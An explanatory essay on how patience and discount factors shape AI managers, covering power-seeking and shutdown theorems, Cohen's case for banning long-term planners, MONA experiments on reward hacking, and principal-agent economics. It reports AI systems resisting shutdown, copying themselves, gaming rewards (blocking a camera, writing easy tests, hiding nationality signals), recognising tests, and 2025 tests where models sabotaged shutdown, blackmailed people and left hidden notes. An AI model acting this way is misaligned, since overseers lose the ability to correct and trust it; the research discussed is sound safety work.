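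There is some evidence that selection can favour caution over profit. Blume and Easley describe a model by the economists Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise the expected value of their dividends. These firms keep limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses is almost certain to bankrupt them, while firms that follow other rules may survive indefinitely. An AI manager that kept larger reserves might therefore outlast one that served its shareholders better.

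An agent can forecast long-run consequences well without caring about them, so easy forecasting does not imply patience. This objection does not affect the selection argument, because selection favors agents that save and bet accurately, whatever their motives. But those agents may be saving for any purpose and need not care about bridges.

### What institutions could gain

Hanson thinks neglect of the long run is arguably the world's biggest problem today, and that it leads people to tolerate avoidable risks to humanity's survival. He calls the move to longer views a "race to the top" because each firm, city or nation would benefit from learning to plan well even if no other did.

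Sealing the bridge deck earns about 3.3% a year, so even a patient manager should defer it when the city can invest at 4%. Patience still helps, because a patient manager would keep the money invested while an impatient one would spend it.

Patience has a clearer advantage in preparing for disasters. Suppose a city has a 2% chance of flooding in any year. An official who serves four years has only about an 8% chance of facing a flood, so most officials who neglect the flood barrier will never have to answer for it. An AI manager that expected to answer for the city's losses over fifty years would have a 64% chance of facing one.

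Funding for research with distant benefits would depend more on interest rates. A project that turns $1 million into $2 million of benefits over thirty years earns about 2.3% a year, which is a poor return when the market pays 4%. If patient saving pushes the market rate down to 1%, both this project and the bridge deck become worth funding, even for managers who are not especially patient. Trammell and Patel expect saving to lower interest rates much less after full automation, because robots will stay useful even as they multiply. Most of the extra saving would then enrich its owners. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to exceed anything on record unless governments tax capital heavily.

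Patience might also restrain a powerful AI. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI far more capable than people that places no value on their welfare. If people produce 100 units a year, the AI could take all 100 once and ruin them, or take 50 every year. At a discount rate of 10%, the yearly 50 is worth 550 today, so a patient AI leaves people enough to keep producing. If the AI expects to be replaced within about a year and so has a discount factor of 0.37, the yearly 50 is worth only 79, and the AI takes all 100. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted and that people can neither punish nor escape. Even under the patient AI, people would lose half of what they produced, and others argue that patience would itself give an AI a reason to seek power.

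All of these gains depend on the quality of the plans, and Hanson thinks poor long-term plans are one of the main obstacles to taking a long view. He observes that a failed five-year plan can wreck a planner's career, but planners may retire comfortably before a bad fifty-year plan fails. He proposes prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes, to reward good long-range forecasts, though he admits that people have little experience with long-term ones.

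An AI manager could also be more patient than the people it serves would like. If a city's residents want to spend more now, a manager that saves for their great-grandchildren is overruling them. Hanson says that creating powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people gives him "pause", but he fears that refusing to create them would leave the future permanently neglected. Residents can instead vote for a lower discount rate or a protected repair fund, and tell the AI to follow that decision.

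## The view that far-sighted AI is the greater danger

Some AI safety researchers think a far-sighted AI manager is less likely to let residents overrule it, because it would lose more by being overruled. Almost any goal that takes fifty years is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation, controls plenty of resources and has influence over the people around it. A system that counts only this afternoon's results gains little from any of these. Patience raises other worries, such as collusion between sellers, but the main one is resistance to human control. On this view, it may be safer to build short-sighted systems on purpose.

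### What it is worth to stay in operation

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and nothing once people shut it down. The value of continuing is then

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This comes to 5 when γ is 0.8 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Now suppose the agent can prevent a shutdown by giving up 20 units of reward, perhaps because it has to spend time copying itself to another server. That is worthwhile only when γ exceeds 0.95. The same formula gives the value of resources and influence. For a machine that adds 1 to its reward at every step, the agent would pay up to 5 at the lower discount factor and up to 100 at the higher one.

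How much reward an agent would give up to continue depends heavily on the length of a step. If each step lasts a year, a factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5.3%, which is ordinary for a business. An agent with the same yearly rate that acts once a day has a daily factor of about 0.99986, so it values continuing at roughly 7,100 days of reward and would readily give up 20 days' reward to do so. A short planning horizon removes this incentive more reliably. An agent that counts the next ten steps in full and ignores the rest values continuing at ten steps of reward, so it would not give up 20.

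Frequent replacement makes an agent behave impatiently, but it can also strengthen the agent's reason to resist replacement. Suppose an agent has a yearly discount factor of 0.99 and a 37% chance of staying in service each year, and cares only about what happens while it is in service. Continuing is worth about 1.6 times one year's reward to it, but 100 times if it can permanently prevent its replacement.

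A patient agent will not necessarily resist shutdown. If an attempt to resist reduces its reward by 20 and works one time in four, resisting is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor γ exceeds 0.9875. An agent that cannot interfere will shut down however patient it is, and an agent's goals might include letting its owners stop it.

### Power and the discount factor

An agent that earns the same reward at every step is a special case. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers goals in general. It uses Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy chooses actions to maximize total discounted reward.

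"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3.

Turner and colleagues proved that if one action leads to a copy of all the options that another action offers, plus some extra ones, then most reward functions favour the first action. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards between states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. The result holds at every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires.

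Their result about shutdown covers many more environments, but they proved it only for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, the limiting case where γ equals 1. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, and there are usually many other states where it could end up instead, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, such agents tend to avoid dying even though most of the reward functions are unrelated to the game's score.

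A small example shows how the discount factor, γ, affects whether an agent avoids shutdown. The agent can go left into permanent shutdown, or right through a corridor to any one of 99 rooms, where it stays. Each place, including shutdown, carries a random reward between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent compares only shutdown with the corridor, so it avoids shutdown for half of all reward functions. The share rises with γ as 0.5 + 0.49γ, reaching 89% when γ is 0.8 and 98.5% when γ is 0.99. Even a fairly impatient agent usually avoids shutdown here, because going right carries no extra penalty. Patience makes more difference when resisting shutdown carries a large penalty.

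Impatience also does not rule out every kind of power-seeking. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), notes that greedier policies might gather short-term power, while patient ones gather long-term power.

The theorems are weaker evidence about the systems that developers actually train. They describe what is optimal for most reward functions, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. Learned behaviour is also rarely optimal in complicated environments, and in most real tasks the agent sees only part of the situation. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they say they do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else.

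Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results cover a wide range of decision-makers that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. Which settings training tends to produce is still an open question.

### The case for banning some long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues for restrictions on what it calls long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to prefer plans they expect to better serve a goal over a long time horizon. The main examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

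Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in an interview with Jakub Kraus. People deliver the reward through some physical process, such as a program that records a score. A capable enough agent could work out that controlling this process might bring it the maximum reward, whatever people thought of its work. If it could test the idea without losing much and had a way to succeed, it would probably take control. After that, it would mainly try to stop anyone from interrupting the reward. The risk of interruption would never fall to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to gather more resources to reduce it.

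That last reason is stronger when the agent's horizon is longer. Suppose an agent that has taken control receives a reward of 1 at each step, faces a 1% chance of interruption per step, and can cut that chance to 0.5%. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the value of continuing rises from about 50 to 67. With γ at 0.8, it rises by less than 0.1, so even an easy precaution may not be worth the effort.

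Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. The agent may take a real opportunity, and a capable agent may notice that an opportunity is fake and behave well until someone deploys it. Cohen expects sandbox tests to work for a while and then fail on the first agents that recognize them as tests.

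Cohen and his co-authors therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggested using training compute as a crude measure of capability, with exemptions for systems that purely imitate people. He accepts that such a law would stop some harmless systems, and thinks that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent". He still supports a ban because, he argues, nobody knows how to build those reliably.

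The argument depends on whether capable agents will treat reward itself as the goal. Cohen says this is much less plausible for humans, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they asked for. He can't say what makes people different, because nobody understands the brain well enough. If training can make AI systems different in the same way, the case for a broad ban is considerably weaker.

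### Thornley's theorem about patience

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a similar worry without assuming that an agent cares about reward. He assumes only that the agent acts as if it has preferences, and asks how to design one that pursues goals competently but leaves its shutdown button alone.

Two of Thornley's theorems suggest that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that their shutdown button be pressed, or prefer that it not be, and will act on that preference if doing so requires no sacrifice. In practice, interfering with the button takes time and energy, which might deter them. His third theorem concerns how much they would give up to interfere.

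Thornley's example is an agent that aims to discover facts and would rather discover 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. This takes very little patience, since an exponential discounter has the same preference whenever its discount factor γ is above 0.495. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, it discovers 50 facts at the first step and then people shut it down. If it spends the first step blocking the button, it discovers no facts at that step and 101 at the second. Thornley shows that the agent will prefer to block the button. With a γ of 0.99, it would do this even if it had to give up 99 facts at the first step.

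The general proof works in much the same way. Suppose an agent prefers continuing to shutting down, and is patient enough to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It prefers the loss followed by the gain to continuing as before, and it prefers continuing as before to shutting down. It will therefore accept the loss if that is necessary to avoid shutdown. By similar reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down will accept a loss to get its shutdown button pressed. Thornley concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability".

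Developers could try to train agents to dislike interfering with their shutdown button. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that this had worked, because an agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference it encountered in training. It could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. A patient agent would also give up more to find a method nobody had thought of.

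An agent that violates one of the theorem's conditions may be safe. One condition is that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley is exploring agents that have no preference between some outcomes.

He also calls impatient agents promising, but patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful. People can instead increase the penalty for interference. In the simple shutdown calculation, raising the penalty for resistance from 20 to 200 raises the threshold for γ from 0.95 to 0.995.

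### Building short-sighted systems on purpose

Cohen described to Kraus a design in which an agent works with a person inside a sealed room. The work is divided into episodes, each a complete run of a task that ends with a score, and the agent is designed to maximize only its score in the current episode. When the person presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may predict how its advice will affect the world, but those effects come too late to change its score. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy.

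Yoshua Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors on the *Science* article, went further in a later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in which he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to keep the benefits of long-term planning while training an agent on one step at a time. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking is still common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the tests meant to check their work.

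Suppose a city uses MONA to train its bridge manager. The manager proposes an action, such as sealing the deck. An engineer then judges how useful the action is likely to be over the coming decades and gives it an approval score, without waiting to see what happens. Training adds this score to any immediate reward and adjusts the manager to raise the total for that step alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the action with everything that followed:

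Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r is the reward at each step and a is the engineer's approval. The manager can learn to seal the deck even though its discount factor in training is zero, because the engineer considers long-run effects when deciding what to approve.

The difference matters if the manager could tamper with the bridge's sensors in the first year to make later inspections look good. Ordinary training would reinforce the tampering once the good inspections arrived. Under MONA, the manager gains nothing from it unless the engineer approves of the tampering itself. Farquhar and colleagues proved formally that an agent under MONA has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent may still have a reason to mislead the engineer about the current step.

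### What happened in the MONA experiments

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

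In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten version. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality.

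Both of these tasks had only two steps. To test longer sequences, the researchers used a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect twice the reward. The fully short-sighted agent did the task properly, while agents trained over longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed, but there was still a range of horizons in which it succeeded without cheating.

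The method depends on the overseer judging actions before their results are known, because scoring the real outcomes would recreate ordinary training. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals came back.

This restriction can keep an AI from learning good strategies that people don't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it. They proposed the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought people could still detect and correct.

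*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026), a follow-up on the camera task, shows how much MONA's results depend on the overseer. In the original team's published data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with scores from simple learned models. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

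Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that has barely learned the task has little chance to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training could bring back competence, cheating or both.

### Objections to short-sighted AI

A short-sighted agent has no reason of its own to protect anything that matters only later. In Turner and colleagues' framework, an agent that gives some weight to the future tends not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. An agent with a γ of 0 will break the vase for any small gain. The impatient AI in Thompson's model, which ruins the people it takes from, has the same fault on a larger scale. MONA deals with part of this problem, because an overseer can refuse to approve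 actions with harmful later effects. But the overseer may miss some of those effects, as when an engineer forgets about road salt and approves a plan that lets a bridge rust.

Short-horizon training may also fail to produce short-horizon goals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict the next piece of text and still write coherent paragraphs, so training on single steps can produce behaviour that spans many. They say MONA removes an incentive for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that a model won't do it. A model might already have goals that extend beyond the training episode, or it might pursue such goals because its developers gave it a particular character.

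Competition may be the hardest problem. Kraus suggested to Cohen that businesses will by default build AI without limits on planning, and a company that accepts such limits could lose customers to one whose system plans freely. In the programming experiment, a buyer who could judge quality would have preferred MONA because it produced better code, but one who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the system that cheated. To address competition, Cohen proposes a legal ban, with treaties or limits on access to computing resources to cover other countries. The ban would have to hold even when a forbidden system offered large and visible profits.

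### The trade-off for a pension fund

A pension fund needs a manager that gives weight to payments forty years away. If the manager gets value only from the years in which it runs the fund, the same discount factor also determines how much it would give up to stay in charge:

| Yearly discount factor | Value today of $1 million due in 40 years | Most it would pay to stay in charge |
|---|---|---|
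| 0.8 | $133 | 5 years' reward |
| 0.95 | $129,000 | 20 years' reward |
| 0.99 | $669,000 | 100 years' reward |

If resisting dismissal means giving up 20 years' reward, a manager just impatient enough not to resist values a distant pension at about 13 cents on the dollar. The trustees could hardly trust it with a 25-year-old's savings. A manager that takes pensions seriously has good reason to resist dismissal, even if it earns nothing for itself and only expects its successor to invest badly.

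The trustees can make it harder for the manager to resist them, for example by keeping the fund's accounts and the manager's off switch out of its reach. They can also do the long-term planning themselves and use a short-sighted manager whose every step needs their approval. Heath warns that a trading system can earn steady small gains while building up exposure to a rare, very large loss, and can choose positions that keep its measured risk low. MONA would remove the incentive to assemble such a position over many steps, but it would not stop a single unsafe trade that looked safe to the trustees. If the trustees can't recognise the first steps of a good forty-year plan, they won't approve them, and the manager won't learn to take them.

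## The view that institutions set the time horizon of the AI they use

Pension trustees who hire an AI manager decide what to ask of it and when to judge the results. Some people think these decisions matter more than anything in the AI itself, because they expect an AI to pursue whatever target its principal sets, over the period in which the principal judges it. The same model could then neglect bridges in a city that scores it on this year's spending, but maintain them in a city that scores it on projected costs over fifty years.

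On this view, an AI's owner chooses the period over which it is evaluated, and can choose well or badly. The simplest version predicts that a model will be as patient as it is instructed to be, and some models do follow a stated interest rate when choosing between sooner and later sums. People who expect AI to favour the short run also base their argument on scoring, but they think the score will nearly always measure short-run results.

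### The AI system as an employee

Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to serve the employer's interests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the economist Andrew Koh apply this work to AI in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). An employment contract can't cover every situation, and a developer has the same difficulty specifying a training reward. For example, a city might reward an agent for low spending and few complaints but forget to account for rust.

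An AI system differs from an employee in that its principal can, at least in theory, choose its preferences, including its patience. Hadfield and Koh point out that this matters in bargaining, where it often pays to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. In the standard model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum, which loses value to them with every round. The side that makes the first offer gets

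share = (1 − δ₁₂) / (1 − δ₁₁ × δ₁₂)

where δ₁₁ is its own discount factor per round and δ₁₂ is the other side's. If both factors are 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If its owner sends an AI negotiator with a factor of 0.99, and the other side knows this, the share rises to 92%. If the other side then does the same, the split returns to about half each. So the patience an owner builds into an AI system may reflect what wins negotiations, not how much the owner cares about the future. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys some of the value at stake. That could happen if neither side knew how patient the other was and both held out too long.

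Whether owners will choose longer evaluation windows also depends on how quickly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test new drugs. Two of the three had already set out their general outlook in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

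Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss discounting, but their argument applies to it fairly directly. A firm that budgets by the year and reports by the quarter will probably pass both habits on to the AI that takes over its planning. The firm can replace the model in an afternoon, but changing the budget cycle may take years and meet resistance from the finance department. Kapoor and colleagues do think institutions can change, and they call them an important source of stability that needs serious reform.

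They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will look most impressive on the parts of a job that an institution can measure, which makes it more important to know what happens to the rest of the job.

### Rewarding one task and not another

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analyze what happens to the parts of a job that are hard to measure. In one example, a worker produces goods on a machine the firm owns and is also supposed to maintain it. The firm can count the goods, but accountants usually write down a machine's value on a fixed schedule based on what it cost, so the books don't show whether the worker maintained it.

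A human bridge manager might face a similar choice between handling complaints, which the city can measure, and upkeep, which it can't. Suppose she willingly spends 20 hours a week on each. The city offers a bonus for each hour of complaint handling, so she does more of it. Because longer weeks tire her, she cuts one hour of upkeep for every two hours she adds to complaints. An hour of complaint handling is worth $50 to the city.

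| | Hours on complaints | Hours on upkeep | Weekly value if an hour of upkeep is worth $50 | Weekly value if it is worth $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 20 | 20 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Small bonus | 28 | 16 | $2,200 | $3,800 |
| Large bonus | 36 | 12 | $2,400 | $3,600 |

With the large bonus she works 48 hours instead of 40. If upkeep is the more valuable task, the city still ends up $400 a week worse off, before counting the cost of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus in cases like this:

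best bonus per hour = (b₁ − s × b₂) / (1 + R)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the values of an hour of measured and unmeasured work, and s is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. R grows with measurement error and with the employee's dislike of uncertain pay. When upkeep is worth $150 an hour, the top line is 50 − 0.5 × 150, or −25, so the city should offer no bonus. This would still be true if the city measured complaints perfectly, which would reduce R to zero.

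The effect is more extreme if the employee doesn't mind which task she does. Even the smallest bonus then leads her to spend all her time on the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain some puzzling features of real contracts. Home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant, while commercial building contracts often do. In their explanation, commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can check the quality of the work and needn't fear that the builder will rush it. Fast-food chains typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee running a nearly identical restaurant kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar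 of sales, but also bore the loss if neglect reduced the restaurant's value.

Although nobody in this model discounts the future, a city that cares about the next fifty years can end up with a neglected deck if it rewards the wrong thing.

### Evidence from companies

The best-known evidence that targets shorten executives' horizons comes from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They surveyed 401 financial executives, about 10% of those they approached, and interviewed 20 more. They asked the executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

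Another question comes close to isolating the effect of the target. It described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if earnings would match analysts' forecast, but at 59% if the project would push earnings ten cents a share below it. The project and its returns were the same in both cases, so neither impatience nor poor foresight can easily explain the drop.

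Graham and colleagues expected more executives to go ahead with the project when the company was going to miss the forecast by a wide margin anyway, because the project could no longer affect whether the company hit it. But the average chance executives gave of going ahead was only 52%. Executives may care about how far they miss a forecast as well as whether they miss it.

The survey measured what people said they would do, and those who replied may not be typical. Most of the executives who gave up value also thought the choice was appropriate, because a missed target could cause a damaging fall in the share price. If they were right about the market, their short horizon was a response to how investors react.

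*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matched American companies listed on the stock market with unlisted companies of similar size in the same industry, on the assumption that the unlisted ones face less pressure for quick results. Between 2002 and 2011, the unlisted companies' yearly investment in buildings and equipment averaged 6.8% of their assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. The unlisted companies also responded more to opportunities, as measured by sales growth. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they raised investment by about 1.2% of assets, compared with about 0.3% for listed companies.

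Unlisted companies could differ from listed ones in many other ways, so Asker and colleagues ran two further checks. They found that companies that joined the stock market without raising new money invested less afterwards than before. Listed and unlisted companies responded equally to opportunities in industries where share prices did not react to earnings news, and managers therefore had no reason to cut investment to impress shareholders. The pattern did not hold for the largest tenth of listed companies, which were more responsive than unlisted ones, and the data did not cover research spending.

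*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of American corporations to compare listed and unlisted companies. Both groups invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that companies shifted investment towards research after joining the stock market and cut research after leaving it. In *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), three of the researchers conclude that making it harder to raise money on public markets could reduce American research spending.

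The tax data are more representative and include research, perhaps the investment with the longest horizon, so a stock market listing probably doesn't make companies short-sighted in general. But Feldman and colleagues found that listed companies' lead in research shrank when shareholders pressed harder for earnings, so both studies support the narrower claim that pressure for earnings reduces investment.

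Sceptics doubt that short-termism does much damage overall. The economist Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), notes that critics had been accusing American companies of it for more than three decades. The long-run harm should have appeared by then, but corporate profits were near record highs. If listed companies had been passing up good long-term projects, venture capital funds should have earned high returns by backing them, but their returns had been unremarkable for years. The legal scholar Mark Roe, in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), adds that American research spending had been rising. Investment in plant and equipment had weakened, but it had also weakened in rich countries where stock markets matter much less.

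These arguments are hard to reconcile with the idea that quarterly reporting has severely damaged American business. They are compatible with the survey's findings, since executives admitted mostly to small sacrifices, and small losses at many companies might hardly show up in national profits. The arguments also matter for choosing an AI manager's target. A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years. If Kaplan and Roe are right that investors mostly judge this well, an AI manager judged on the share price would have reason to look much further ahead than one judged on this quarter's earnings.

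### Evidence from voters

Governments have no share price, but they answer to voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with American presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending to prepare for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in future damage.

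An AI system advising a government on how to win votes would therefore have reason to recommend waiting for a flood and then spending generously on relief, even if the system itself were patient. The voters may not be impatient either. They can see a relief cheque but not the damage a flood barrier prevented, so they may be rewarding the work they can see.

### What changes when the employee is an AI

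All of this evidence concerns people, whose work is guided by more than their contracts. Hadfield and Koh stress that working relationships depend on shared norms to fill the gaps in contracts. For example, an engineer knows she should report rust even if her contract doesn't mention it. They argue that AI agents will need something similar, because developers typically train them to pursue narrow goals, such as maximizing the number of customers served. Language models learn from human writing and can describe professional norms well, but they may not follow those norms when they conflict with a target.

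Human norms may not protect the long run very well, though. In the executives' survey, only 8% said their company might change its accounting assumptions to reach a target, compared with the 80% who would cut research, maintenance and similar spending. Graham and colleagues suggest that recent accounting scandals, such as Enron's, had deterred executives from tampering with the books, or at least from admitting to it. Norms seem to have restrained dishonesty much more than neglect of the future. Agents given revenue targets have made sham trades, which suggests that an AI manager without these norms might be less honest than a human one, but it might not be much more short-sighted.

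Concern for reputation can even make short-termism worse. More than three quarters of the executives said that their reputation outside the company was one reason they wanted to hit earnings targets, while only 40% mentioned bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one told the researchers. An AI system has no career to protect, but its developer wants to keep its customers, who may judge the system by the same quarterly figures.

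A good reputation for long-term work also depends on a record of who did what. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that let people and companies build a track record, and that some agents might be able to erase or falsify theirs. If a city discovers after twenty years that a bridge was neglected, it might struggle to identify which version of which model was responsible.

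The fixed-wage result depends most on conscience. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without reward because they take some pleasure in it. Without that assumption, a fixed wage would buy no upkeep. For an AI system, the closest equivalent of a fixed wage is an instruction with no score attached. The city asks the system to handle complaints and look after the deck, and leaves it to divide the work sensibly. This might work better than it does with people, since an AI system needn't dislike work. But if training has taught the system to concentrate on whatever earns a score, it may neglect upkeep even when nothing is being scored.

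An AI system also doesn't get tired the way a human manager does. It could answer every complaint and read every inspection report, so its tasks might barely compete for its time, and s in the bonus formula might be close to zero for its own work. But the city's budget is still limited. Each dollar the system spends on new railings leaves one dollar less for the deck, so s equals 1 for money. In that case, rewarding only visible improvements makes sense only if a dollar spent on them is worth more than a dollar spent on the deck.

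### Aims that no contract sets

The view is wrong to the extent that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them. Hadfield and Koh write that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Claude also tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself when it expected to lose its memory.

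The notes are particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that the principal sets the horizon, because they could only be useful after the current task was over. However, these were safety tests, which researchers often design to bring out bad behaviour. The tests show that a model can act on aims its users didn't give it, but they are poor evidence of how often a model in charge of a maintenance budget would do so.

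Researchers also disagree about whether language models have settled preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite one study in which models chose much like the consistent decision-makers of economics textbooks, including in choices over time, and another that questions whether their preferences are stable or easy to steer. Unstable preferences would support the view in one way, because the model would have few firm preferences that conflict with the city's wishes, but they would also weaken it, because a fifty-year target may not have a lasting effect on the model.

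Changing the target can also have unintended effects. In an experiment that Hadfield and Koh describe, researchers trained a model to write computer code with security flaws. When a user later complained about their spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. If a company trains a model to maximise quarterly profit, the model's behaviour might likewise change in areas unrelated to profit, though the researchers did not test this.

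Either the city or the developer may set the horizon, since the city's instructions may not undo what the developer's training rewarded. If the two conflict, the city may get a manager that describes its fifty-year plan fluently but still spends the money on railings.

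## How training shapes the time horizon of an AI system

The way a developer trains an AI manager partly determines whether a city can give it a fifty-year outlook. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The developer has to decide how much to count rewards that arrive long after the actions that led to them.

### The discount factor and the effective horizon

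The textbook method credits each action with the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. MONA cuts this sum short after one step. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gives a rough idea of how many steps matter. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 steps when γ is 0.999. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still have some influence. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

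A span of 100 steps lasts ten seconds for a program that plays a video game and acts ten times a second, but more than eight years for one that manages a bridge and makes one decision a month.

Designers often choose a discount factor (γ) below 1 even when they care equally about every step. If a task never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity under two different policies, making them hard to compare. Discounting also makes learning more stable. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by adding the next reward to γ times their own estimate of the next situation's value. If each estimate adds an error of 1 in the same direction, the errors build up to 100 when γ is 0.99 and to 1,000 when it is 0.999. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how such errors compound and can make learning collapse, especially when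 rewards are rare or delayed.

A third reason is that the agent's model of the world may be wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent plans with a model estimated from limited data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than the true horizon, even when the policy is judged over the true horizon. With a longer horizon, more policies could come out as the best, so the agent is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of quirks in its data. A manager with three winters of records might therefore keep its bridges in better condition over fifty years by planning ten years ahead rather than fifty. This resembles the as-if discounting that Gabaix and Laibson described, except that the designer introduces it deliberately.

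The discount factor γ belongs to the formula that adjusts the system during training. It is not a preference of the finished system, which can run without it. The finished system keeps behaviour that earned a high return under that formula, and may act on consequences much further ahead than γ would suggest. For example, a bridge manager trained with MONA can learn to seal decks even though its factor is zero. Training on a video game with a factor of 0.999 does not teach a system whether to take $100 now or $110 next year.

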